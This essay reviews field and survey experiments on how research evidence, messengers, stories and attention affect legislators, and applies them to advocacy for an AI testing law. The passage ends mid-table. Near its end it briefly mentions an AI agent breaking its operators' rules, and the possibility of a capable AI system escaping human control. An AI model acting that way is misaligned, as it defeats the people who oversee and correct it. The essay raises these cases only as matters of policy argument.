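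DellaVigna and colleagues also re-analysed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same pattern. In their preferred model, the session persuaded about 42% of municipalities that already sent a reminder letter to use all the recommended wording. For other changes, such as starting to send letters, the rate was about 3%. However, the 42% estimate is imprecise, and a model that gives existing letters no special role also fits the data.

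### More research in bills, but for what purpose?

A city department can change a letter on its own, but a member of Congress has to draft a bill and then find votes for it. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which arranged the meetings between researchers and congressional offices described earlier, tried to influence the drafting. Before the meetings, its staff trained the researchers in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow.

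Crowley and colleagues randomised 226 researchers as well as the offices. Some researchers joined the programme, and the rest received ordinary training materials on working with policymakers. Contact with policymakers fell significantly among those who received only the materials, but not among those in the programme. Researchers may therefore need continuing support to stay in touch with officials.

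In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced a total of 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. The offices with meetings were more likely than the control group to introduce a bill with such language, but no more likely to introduce a bill on children and families at all. The programme therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote bills but not whether they took up the subject.

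The count of bills cannot show whether offices used the research to make decisions. Suppose a senator wants to pay for home visits to new parents. A researcher tells her aide that visits by nurses have worked better than visits by volunteers, and the aide limits the funding to nurses. That is instrumental use, because the finding changed what the bill would do. If the aide instead only adds a sentence about the importance of evidence, the use is symbolic. Crowley and colleagues could have counted both bills as using research.

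The meetings led offices to value research more for understanding issues but not for other purposes, which is some evidence against both instrumental and symbolic use. But the survey of the offices relied on what staff said about themselves, so it does not settle the question. It would be more informative to check whether provisions changed between drafts written before and after the meetings.

Research cited to defend a decision can still affect what happens next. Taylor Scott, who helped design the trial, told Penn State that lawmakers had taken the programme's evidence to colleagues in the other party, which had started useful conversations. Scott and Max Crowley's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that federal bills on behavioural health were more than three times as likely to become law if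 they cited scientific evidence.

That figure does not show that adding citations helps a bill pass. Sponsors with experienced staff may be better at both finding research and winning votes, and an office may put more work into a bill that already has a good chance of passing. Crowley and Scott also developed the programme they were testing, so a trial by an independent team would be valuable.

Some evidence also suggests that politicians choose research to suit their side. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of US policy documents from 1995 to 2021, in which congressional committees led by Democrats cited very few of the same studies as those led by Republicans. We would expect this if each party looked for support for its existing position. But the parties also work on different subjects, which would reduce the overlap even if both read the research fairly.

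Members of the same group later tried a cheaper method. During the pandemic, Scott and colleagues had researchers email short fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff, up to 75 times over about a year. A randomly chosen control group of 1,016 legislators got none. The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for about 200 research-related phrases.

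Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts containing such phrases. The change was small, from an average of 1.36 posts per legislator to 1.59 over 16 months, and about 70% of legislators wrote none. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post by a legislator who had misread a study would still have counted. The trial shows that emails can get politicians to use more research terms in public, but it did not measure votes or policies.

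### How far would rules for AI developers meet these conditions?

In these studies, evidence changed policy most clearly when the change was cheap and simple, met little opposition and fitted an existing routine. The Brazilian mayors also wanted more tax revenue before they saw a study, and a mayor has considerable power to act alone. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously sensitive. They warn that officials may be slower to act on research about policies that cost more, need more technical skill or cause political conflict.

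A law requiring independent tests of AI models has all three of these problems. Someone must pay the evaluators, and the government needs staff who can understand the results. AI companies have a large stake in the details, and President Trump may refuse to sign. Unlike a mayor, a senator who is fully convinced by the evidence still cannot adopt the policy alone.

The mayors also received a different kind of evidence, about how well a policy had worked in places that had tried it. People who warn of extreme AI risk have evidence about the problem, from incidents and tests of what models can do, but much less evidence that a particular rule would prevent a catastrophe. An official could accept everything they say about the danger and still have no good reason to prefer one bill to another.

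AI companies already test their own models, so requiring them to include certain results in their reports would be like changing a letter that a city already sends, while creating a new inspection office would be more like introducing a letter just for a trial. If the comparison holds, a successful pilot of outside testing could lapse when the project ends unless somebody has given the work a permanent budget and staff. Advocates might then gain more by securing that budget and staff than by commissioning another study of whether the pilot worked. Nobody has tested this with AI policy, and a letter about traffic fines is very different from a safety inspection.

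The experiments may also understate the chance that governments will adopt costly policies. Researchers chose cheap changes because they could test them, so the experiments included no expensive ones. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yang of 633 policies that China tested regionally, including carbon trading and insurance against agricultural disasters. The government extended 54% of them to the whole country, twice the rate at which US cities adopted their new letters.

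But Wang and Yang found that the choice of sites and local politicians' extra effort had probably distorted the results of the Chinese trials. A government can adopt an ambitious policy after a trial without good evidence that the policy works elsewhere. Trials of outside testing would have the same weakness if only the AI companies most willing to cooperate took part.

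## Does it matter who delivers the argument?

The Brazilian mayors heard about tax reminders from an association they trusted, so the researchers could not tell how much the evidence itself had persuaded them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran a more direct test in one US state by having a campaigner and a member of the legislature's staff give legislators the same information. In another state, they tested whether research helped professional lobbyists win support.

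### The same briefing from different people

In March 2016 a southern state's legislature was considering 16 bills to help military veterans. The bills were easy to like, but they had drawbacks. One would have reduced the state's revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off.

The campaigner was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the legislators. The staffer worked for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to the campaigner, 29 to the staffer and 28 to neither. For each legislator assigned a meeting, they randomly chose four of the 16 bills to discuss. The campaigner and the staffer gave the same information in person. The researchers checked which bills each legislator cosponsored,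 or publicly signed up to support.

The northern experiments each covered about 200 legislators. In 2016 a college's lobbyist asked them all to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, student aid and building grants for private colleges. The lobbyist also sent each legislator a one-page report on one of the items, and the researchers chose at random which item each legislator's report covered. The report on the grants explained the law behind them, noted that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications, and claimed that the programme had helped create 10,000 jobs. The lobbyist repeated the exercise in 2017. In 2018 the president of a trade association emailed roughly half of the legislators about student aid and did not contact the others.

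| Who gave the information | How | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points (3.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
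| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The campaigner and the lobbyists had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information did influence legislators when it came from the staffer, who may have been more credible as a nonpartisan employee.

### How strong is the evidence for the staffer's advantage?

More than half of the staffer's raw lead of 10 points came from luck. Two of the bills were popular anyway, and the random draw gave the staffer more than his share of them, so he looked more persuasive than he was. Adjusting for each bill's popularity reduced his estimated effect to 4.0 points. The standard error was 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10.

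The staffer's effect in this experiment is not statistically significant. Camp and colleagues report no direct test of the staffer against the campaigner. The two adjusted estimates differ by 5.2 points. A rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Each role also had only one person. Zelizer said in an interview for the Niskanen Center that he had worked for the caucus and held the meetings himself in an earlier experiment. Camp and colleagues indicate that the same staffer gave the briefings in 2016. So the comparison was apparently between a political scientist and a veteran campaigning for a cause, and the two may have differed in much more than their jobs.

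The northern results have other weaknesses. Legislators hardly ever tweeted their support, so the percentages for 2016 are based on nine cases out of a possible 420. Many offices may not have read the emails, although a few replied in ways that showed they had. The lobbyists also made their requests late in the process, and they might have more influence in private or while legislators are still drafting a bill.

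Even so, the 2016 and 2017 estimates make an increase of more than about 2.5 points unlikely. Everyone in these two experiments received the lobbyist's request, and only the research report varied. The results therefore suggest that the report added little to the request, but they don't show that lobbyists have no influence.

### What happened when the briefing was critical

The experiment in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) provides stronger evidence for the staffer. It took place in the same southern legislature a year earlier and covered 76 legislators and a different set of 16 veterans' bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The adjusted difference was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

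The briefings contained reasons as well as facts. One was about students training to be military officers, whose extra courses counted towards a limit on a public scholarship. According to the handout, these students could lose two semesters of funding, and the bill would exempt the extra courses at a cost to the state of at least $200,000 a year. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought.

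The meetings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on the rest (5.2). Everyone would have heard about the bills that reached the floor, so if the meetings had only made legislators aware that a bill existed, they should have had less effect on those bills.

One bill had a serious drafting error, and the staffer's briefing criticized the bill. Of the legislators who were not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both shares were about 16 or 17 points lower among those who were briefed, so legislators did not simply support any bill that a friendly staffer explained to them.

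Zelizer finds this reassuring, but the sponsor had removed the error before the vote, so some legislators seem to have held a fault against the bill that it no longer had. They may have remembered the briefing as a warning and forgotten the reason for it. The error had also provoked opposition from powerful interest groups, which could have made legislators cautious for political reasons. The result needs to be replicated, because Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact and only the difference in votes was statistically significant.

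### Following the person in the next office

A legislator who has had no briefing can follow a colleague who has, which political scientists call cue-taking. In the southern legislature, most members share an office suite, often with a friend from a similar district, so Zelizer could measure whether the effect of a briefing spread among officemates.

Zelizer combined the staffer's meetings from both years and found that legislators cosponsored about 10% of bills when neither they nor an officemate had a briefing. Their own briefing raised this by 4.5 percentage points, and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5 points, even for legislators who had no briefing themselves. For every ten cosponsorships that the briefings produced directly, about eight more followed among officemates. Zelizer can't tell from these data whether the briefed legislators passed on the reasons or just their opinion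 of the bill.

When both officemates received a briefing on the same bill, support rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that a colleague's opinion doesn't simply replace the argument, since a briefing would then have added little for a legislator who already had that opinion. But the extra effect was only just statistically significant, and both officemates received a briefing in only 88 of the 2,080 cases.

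Legislators also seem to have taken cues from colleagues mainly when they had to make a decision. An officemate's briefing raised support by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor, but by only 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In earlier studies, legislators said cues were important for 40% to 75% of their votes, while a study of actual votes found a figure of about 10%. Two studies with more rigorous designs found no substantial effect. One of them used the random allocation of offices in Congress, and legislators may not trust a neighbour assigned by lottery. The state legislators, by contrast, had mostly chosen their officemates.

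A cleaner test would keep the description of a bill the same and vary only the names of its supporters. Gopal and Desmarais designed an experiment like this in *Legislative Support for Environmental Policy Innovation*. They collected 15 letters on environmental policy that state legislators had signed between 2010 and 2020, and linked legislators from different states who had signed the same letters unusually often. They planned to email legislators a summary of a bill from another state, and to tell a random group that a colleague linked to them supported it. Most of the 761 people who signed the letters were Democrats, so even a clear effect would be weak evidence about cues from the other party.

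### Voters on the phone and lobbyists at dinner

Who speaks can also matter because the same words can give a legislator different information depending on who says them. A voter's call about a bill shows that at least one person in the district cares about it, while a lobbyist's call shows only that a client does. According to Camp and colleagues, a field experiment by Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that constituents' calls persuaded them.

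*Call Your Legislator* reports a similar experiment in Michigan, on an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it (LSE article, 2015). The firm immediately connected those who agreed. The chosen legislators were 11 to 12 points more likely to support the bill in the final vote than legislators who received no calls.

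This is stronger evidence of influence on policy than tweets or cosponsorship, because the researchers measured a vote. But it is not good evidence that an argument persuaded legislators. The callers had just heard about the bill from a stranger and had no special knowledge of it. The legislators may have treated the calls as a sign of what voters wanted. If so, they overestimated how strongly voters felt, because a firm had arranged the calls and connected only people who agreed to help.

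The setting can matter even if the request stays the same. *Social Lobbying* (2022), by Christian Grose and colleagues, describes an experiment that a lobbying firm ran in a state legislature. According to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the legislature was California's, and the firm asked a third of legislators to meet in their offices, asked another third to meet at a restaurant and left the rest alone. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

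Legislators in the restaurant group expressed public support over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues report an effect of 12 points. The two figures may measure different things, such as the effects of attending a dinner and of being invited to one, but both are large compared with the results of the emails in the northern state.

Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed in a restaurant and have fewer interruptions. A meal also takes time, so accepting the invitation shows some commitment to the conversation. The dinners may therefore have succeeded because legislators listened to the argument properly for the first time. But a legislator who supports a policy after a pleasant dinner, and wouldn't have after hearing the same case in an office, is responding at least partly to something other than the merits of the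 case. The experiment can't separate the effects of mood, attention and personal obligation. It also doesn't show how much of organised interests' influence depends on paying for this kind of access.

### Do politicians listen to the other side?

In California, the dinners worked least well with legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. Zelizer found something similar even though his staffer was officially neutral. To estimate how likely a legislator was to support a bill, he calculated how often that legislator had cosponsored the same bills as its sponsor:

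similarity = other bills that both cosponsored ÷ other bills that the sponsor cosponsored

When similarity was low, briefings made little difference. At the average similarity of 17%, legislators cosponsored 10.7% of bills with a briefing and 5.1% without. Zelizer concludes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018) that the information increased polarisation, because it helped potential supporters make up their minds without winning over opponents.

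This may not mean that opponents distrusted the staffer. Suppose that legislators cosponsor a bill when their enthusiasm reaches 8 out of 10, and that a briefing adds one point. A legislator who starts at 7 will sign. One who starts at 3 will move just as much, but a researcher who counts signatures will see no effect. The pattern was also clear only when Zelizer measured similarity in the session of the experiment. It was weaker and no longer significant when he used the previous session, which is a safer choice because the briefings could not have affected it.

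The two parties may also trust different experts, which could be another reason committees led by Democrats and those led by Republicans cite so few of the same studies. To test this, researchers would need to give both parties the same findings and vary only the institution named as the source.

### Is trust a substitute for judging the argument?

Relying on a trusted source can be reasonable. A legislator who can't check a claim has to decide how much to trust the speaker, and it makes sense to give less weight to someone who would make the same claim whether or not it was true.

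Suppose that half of all bills are good. A lobbyist who is paid to praise a particular bill will praise it either way, so after hearing the lobbyist a legislator should still think that the chance it is good is 50%. A neutral staffer who judges good and bad bills correctly 80% of the time is more useful. By the rules of probability, the chance that a bill is good after the staffer praises it is:

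(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

The numbers are invented, but they show how listeners can reasonably respond differently to the same words from different speakers. Political scientists have built models on this idea. In one that Camp and colleagues cite, lobbyists have little influence if legislators consider their goals extreme. The models also allow exceptions, such as when legislators can verify a claim or when lobbyists must protect their reputation because they will return the next year.

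Several findings fit this view of trust. Legislators supported a bill less after the staffer criticised it, so they took some account of what he said. A briefing still had an effect when a colleague had received one too. In the same Niskanen Center interview, the host describes research that found members of Congress follow their best-informed colleagues and switch when someone else becomes better informed. For example, when a member joins a new committee, their usual cosponsors start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects.

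Other findings fit less well. The northern lobbyists' reports included facts that an aide could have checked, such as the share of grant applications the state had funded, but these made no detectable difference. The lobbyists also had long relationships with the legislature, which should have given them a reason to be honest. And meeting a lobbyist in a restaurant doesn't make the lobbyist more reliable.

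Trust probably works in both ways, depending on how much effort a legislator makes. A legislator may choose an adviser carefully and then follow the advice without asking for reasons. This is sensible if the adviser is good, but the legislator won't notice the adviser's mistakes.

### Who could make the case about AI?

Trust probably matters most for the claim that a more capable AI system could escape human control, because that is the claim legislators are least able to check. Organisations that exist to warn about AI may be in the position of the veterans' campaigner, who had the same facts as the staffer. Legislators may suspect AI companies, on the other hand, of shaping rules to suit their business. Lists of expert signatories are one attempt to gain credibility from people with less obvious motives.

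Advocates might do better to take their case to committee staff or nonpartisan advisers, who have time to question it and can then brief legislators. These advisers can also test the argument and drop any weak premise they find. The evidence for this approach is limited, though. No veterans' group employed a lobbyist in the southern state, so legislators heard little from anyone else, whereas on AI they would also hear from well-funded companies. Zelizer himself doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue.

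If his results do carry over, briefings would mainly help legislators who are already inclined to support a safety bill but have not studied it. It would make sense to start with the sponsors' usual allies and officemates, and to brief them shortly before a vote. The briefings would have to be accurate and up to date, because legislators might repeat an adviser's mistake to each other, or keep opposing a bill over a flaw its sponsor had already fixed.

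## Do stories persuade decision-makers better than data?

Experiments with legislators only partly support the common advice from funders and advocacy trainers to tell a human story. In one experiment about AI, stories attracted about as much interest as expert information. In another about childcare, a story seems to have made legislators less willing to act.

### Why a story might work

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons why a narrative might persuade. A narrative shows how causes and consequences fit together, which helps the audience understand facts that would otherwise mean little to them. It also conveys what a situation feels like to the people in it. And people absorbed in a story seem less likely to argue with its message. Campaigners may welcome that last effect, but it is a drawback for anyone who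 wants officials to weigh reasons, because arguing back is part of weighing them.

The effect of stories may also last. Winett and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies in which the average effect was small but about as large after two weeks (0.16 standard deviations) as immediately (0.14). A legislator can also easily retell a story to an officemate without notes, which could matter a lot if opinions spread between neighbouring offices as they did in the southern legislature.

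In 2010, Jones and McBeth built these ideas into a theory of policymaking called the Narrative Policy Framework. According to the framework, policy stories on any subject have a setting, characters, a plot and a moral, and the moral is usually the policy the teller wants. The letter to the Senate about AI testing fits this template.

According to the framework, stories affect what individuals believe and feel, coalitions use them to compete for influence, and some become part of a whole society's culture. Researchers in this tradition see policymaking as largely a contest between stories. That view is hard to test as a whole, but it has a testable implication that people should respond more to a case told as a story than to the same case made without one.

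### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared stories with expert information on AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting each to a webinar about AI for state legislators.

The researchers randomly varied the email's content and how it framed AI. The content was a narrative, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank with a link to its website. The framing was either ethics or technological competition, which made six versions. One narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts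 are just as important*, 2024).

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the background email, narratives increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. The ethical and competition frames were also equally effective, among both Republicans and Democrats.

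These percentages are relative, so they can make a small difference look large. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 offices respond to the background email. About 64 would respond to expert information and 67 to a story, a difference of three offices. The lower the real figure is, the fewer extra offices a 34% increase represents.

A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to know more, not that anyone believed the message or supported a policy because of it. Some of the increase may also have come from the linked material, because a story or a fact sheet about AI is probably more interesting than a think tank's website. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer, since both offered something to read about AI.

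Scott and colleagues report that earlier experiments also got legislators to look at research by using emotional or threatening language, economic evidence about the legislators' own states, or signs that the research was relevant to them or their states. An advocate without a good story could therefore try economic figures for the legislator's state.

Schiff and Schiff were right to vary the story and the frame separately. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* compared a brief about saving lives, which included stories of young people, with a brief about saving money, which had only data. If policymakers preferred the first brief, they might have liked the stories, or they might have cared more about lives than money.

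The AI emails went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was a minor issue in most state legislatures. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more with both stories and expert information. So did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. By September 2026 AI was in the headlines, and most offices would already have been aware of it without an email.

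The equal appeal of the two frames may not have lasted either. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan but later developments raise doubts about whether it will stay that way. Neither frame was about human extinction, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would respond to one that was.

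### A childcare story that may have backfired

In autumn 2019 Winett and colleagues invited 7,387 state legislators to a survey experiment on childcare, and analysed answers from 623. The "argument" version gave about 520 words of reasons for the state to subsidise childcare, help more good providers open, and support training and a living wage for staff.

The "story" version made the same case through Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver with a new baby and another young child. They struggle to find good, affordable child care so that Alisha can go back to work. A third group read the argument and a shortened version of the story, and a fourth read nothing.

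The table shows how each group differed from those who read nothing, in points on seven-point scales. Some figures come from subtracting one reported difference from another.

| | Argument | Story | Argument and short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | +0.04 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| Intention to act on them | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Agreement with reasons in favour | +0.07 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
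| Agreement with reasons against | −0.07 | +0.42 | +0.23 |

The full story reduced legislators' intention to act, meaning how likely they said they were to discuss a policy with colleagues, introduce it for debate or ask staff for a briefing (p = 0.044). It increased their agreement with the reasons against the policies (p = 0.022), but did not significantly reduce their support for the policies. The argument also made no detectable difference to support, so the experiment provides no evidence that legislators respond to plain reasoning.

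The evidence that the story did harm is fairly weak. The result for intentions only just reached statistical significance, and Winett and colleagues looked at several outcomes. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the group that read nothing. This may have made the groups less comparable, although they remained similar in party, ideology and other characteristics.

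The experiment is better evidence that the story didn't help. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the story's effect on support was between a loss of 0.7 points and a gain of 0.15. Republicans and Democrats differed by about three points, so even a 0.15-point gain would barely have narrowed that gap.

The full story reduced agreement with the reasons in favour more among Republicans than Democrats, and more among fiscal conservatives than fiscal liberals. Fiscal liberals' support averaged 6.4 out of 7 before they read anything, so it had little room to rise.

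In a separate study that autumn, the same story increased support among the general public, whatever their party, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the legislators' response. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had debated childcare before and had voting records in mind. Legislators also have to think about budgets, and they use stories themselves, so they may be more sceptical of other people's. The messages also emphasised that every family should get the help it needs, which may have appealed less to conservatives. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

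The choice of characters may have mattered too. *Informed about whom?* (Cruz, 2022) describes research by Shanto Iyengar finding that stories about individuals make audiences more likely to hold individuals responsible for a problem, and less likely to blame society or the government. One argument against the policies was that parents should plan and budget for the children they choose to have. A legislator who read about Alisha and Jason could have sympathised with them and still thought they should have planned better.

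### One patient against a complaint rate

The childcare story and the argument supported the same conclusion, whereas Cruz tested stories that conflicted with the data. In a pilot survey, he asked Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress, to rate a public hospital. Some read about a patient with a good experience and learned that 20% of reported experiences were unpleasant. Others read about a patient with a bad experience and learned that only 1% were.

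The politicians rated the first hospital 6.8 out of 10 on average and the second 4.3, so they preferred the hospital with twenty times the rate of complaints. In preliminary results, citizens made the same mistake, but their ratings were closer, at 6.5 and 4.8.

A single patient should hardly affect anyone's view of a hospital if they know the overall rate. The survey gave the politicians that rate, and most people would expect them to use it. Some may have assumed that the survey described the patient because the case was typical, which would make their answers a little more reasonable.

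The rest of the survey, which had usable answers from 290 politicians, gave weaker results. Politicians who read about one person's bad experience of a public service remembered slightly more of the text than those who read that 30% of users had complained, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Politicians also chose between newspaper headlines about wildfires and droughts. About four in five chose droughts, and writing one of the headlines as a personal story made no significant difference. Stories therefore had a clearer effect on politicians' judgement than on their attention.

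Stories may have worked better in Chile because the politicians had no earlier opinion of the hospital. Childcare policy was already familiar to the American legislators, and their parties disagreed strongly about it. The Brazilian officials and the Danish councillors seemed to differ in the same way.

The tasks also differed, because supporting childcare subsidies means spending money that could go elsewhere and rating a hospital does not. Someone can feel strongly about a patient's treatment and still vote against a larger budget for the hospital.

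### Stories that worked on citizens

If stories move the public but not legislators, advocates could try to reach legislators through their voters, as Winett and colleagues suggest. A climate experiment with citizens shows that this approach has promise but may face an obstacle.

For *The narrative of policy change* (2023), Page, Ruebeck and Walsh recruited about 6,000 Americans who believed that humans cause climate change but didn't know that the government had recently made progress on it. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large climate law that Congress passed in 2022. Half of these people then watched a five-minute cartoon about Annie, whose dog dies in a heatwave. She recruits people for a climate march, thousands come, and a climate bill passes.

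The facts about the law increased people's belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations. The cartoon increased it by another 0.5 standard deviations. It also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about nearby marches. The story still had effects one to four days later, in a survey that participants did not know was connected to the first.

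This was not a clean test of a story against data, because the cartoon also gave reasons to act, such as the claim that marches had helped women win the vote. People who watched only the video about the law heard a less complete case for acting. The result is also a little troubling, because the cartoon's fictional march did more to convince people that protest works than the video about a real law did.

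The cartoon had no detectable effect on people's efforts to email Congress. This matters for anyone hoping to reach legislators through voters, because a particular legislator may never hear about a march or a donation. Only 9% of the participants were Republicans, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how a story would work on the other side of a partisan issue.

Another pair of experiments with citizens is closer to AI risk, because one was about a technical danger that few people have thought about. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a story about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their own lives. An AI system used facts about each person to start the story and suggested ways to continue it. For comparison, some people read a ready-made story about such an attack, and others used the same system to write about something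 unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing a personal story increased support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading a ready-made one, and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. The difference suggests that the ready-made story added only about 0.13. In a similar experiment on cuts to science funding, writing a personal story made the issue feel closer by about as much as it had with satellites, but had little effect on people's attitudes.

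Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellite security to be the less polarising subject. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is encouraging for advocates whose audience is new to AI risk. But the participants were ordinary people who had agreed to spend several minutes writing, which a senator is unlikely to do. The ready-made stories had much smaller effects, and they are closer to what an advocate could send to an office.

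### What a story could do for an AI testing law

A story about AI can help get an office's attention, though a good fact sheet may work just as well. A story can also give a legislator a legitimate reason to change a belief. One well-documented case of an AI agent breaking its operators' rules is enough to disprove the belief that an agent would never do so. The case does not show how often this happens, or whether a more capable system could escape human control altogether. An advocate who uses it to prove either of those things is asking the legislator to make the same mistake as the politicians who judged a hospital by one patient.

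Advocates also have no true story of the AI catastrophe they fear. They can describe a real incident, which supports a more modest claim, or invent a catastrophe, which opponents can dismiss as fiction. The satellite experiment suggests that an imagined disaster can affect citizens' views, but nobody has shown the same for legislators. Fiction has occasionally impressed presidents, but a legislator who already opposes regulation may be much harder to impress.

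A story could backfire when advocates want a legislator to take a position. The childcare experiment suggests that the risk is greatest with people who already oppose the policy. A story about AI testing may therefore be fairly safe until the parties divide over the issue. Advocates could reduce the risk by testing a story on former legislators or aides from both parties, since the public's reaction to Alisha and Jason did not predict how legislators would react.

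A persuasive story can lead to the wrong law. The arrest of Robert Williams is a good reason to restrict how police use facial recognition, but it has little bearing on whether AI companies should let outsiders test their most capable models. After hearing a story in which one reckless engineer is at fault, legislators may want to punish engineers and leave the company's procedures unchanged. Advocates of testing would do better with a case where an outside evaluator could have found the fault before anyone was hurt. Even then, the staff drafting the bill would need technical evidence to decide which tests to require and how much access to give the evaluators.

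## What makes politicians pay attention to an issue?

Legislators can accept an argument, trust the person who made it and still do nothing, because other issues take up their time. Political scientists call the competition among issues for officials' limited attention "agenda-setting". Two accounts of it have been especially influential, and both can be compared with AI's rapid rise in American politics in 2026.

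### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that a policy change needs three things that usually develop separately. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes them as streams of activity.

In the problem stream, people try to convince officials that some condition, such as AI companies testing their own models, is a problem government should deal with. They point to focusing events, statistics and the results of existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists work on possible solutions, often long before anyone in power is interested. They revise one another's ideas and drop those that would not work, would cost too much or would conflict with widely held values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government.

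Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens. Someone then has to persuade officials that a proposal solves the problem they are worried about. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They have to hurry, since the public may lose interest or an election may remove officials who were willing to act.

An incident might draw attention to the problem behind the AI testing bill, and a sympathetic committee chair might provide political support. But if nobody has worked out who counts as an independent evaluator, or what an evaluator may see, senators would have to decide in the few weeks before they turn to other issues.

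On this account, most of the careful arguing happens before the window opens, while specialists can still find and fix the flaws in a proposal. Once it opens, a good proposal that would take a year to draft can lose to a worse one that is ready. Reasoning therefore influences the options officials have much more than the timing of their decisions.

### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on a subject often barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal in a few years. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

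Congress can't follow every subject at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of committee members, agency officials and organised interests. Each group's members tend to share a view of what their issue is about. If they see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, they will think a safety problem calls for only a minor adjustment. Critics outside the group get little response, however good their arguments are.

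The critics can try to change how people see the issue, or take it to other officials, such as a different committee, a court or a state legislature. If that works, new people get involved and bring publicity, which attracts more people, and the old group loses control. Congress may then pass a major law quickly. Afterwards a new group forms around the new rules and most people stop paying attention.

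If Baumgartner and Jones are right, an argument can fail for ten years and then succeed without improving, because different people are listening. The first major law also matters a great deal, since legislators who hurriedly write a poor definition of "independent evaluator" may not return to it for a long time.

Both accounts are easier to apply to the past than to the future, because once a law has passed, a historian can always describe the preceding months as a window or a burst. But both make testable claims. Kingdon would be wrong about the importance of ready proposals if Congress often passed detailed laws that nobody had been working on before a crisis. Baumgartner and Jones would be wrong if policy usually changed a little each year, in step with the evidence.

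### Whose attention do legislators follow?

Social media lets researchers see who took up a subject first. *Bottom Up?* (2026), whose authors include Andreu Casas and Jonathan Nagler, draws on more than 122 million Twitter messages sent in 2018 and 2021 by state and national politicians, media outlets and members of the public. The researchers trained software to identify each message's topic, then analysed how state legislators' attention changed in response to other people's.

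*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a research summary from New York University's CSMaP, reports that state legislators followed the concerns of the public in their own state, especially those of partisans who pay close attention to state politics. They also followed members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, their state's media. Presidents and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had little effect.

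Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used a similar method for AI. He collected 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He estimated how much more Congress said about AI in weeks when the public said more. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in public messages.

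| Subject of the messages | Change in messages from Congress | p-value |
|---|---|---|
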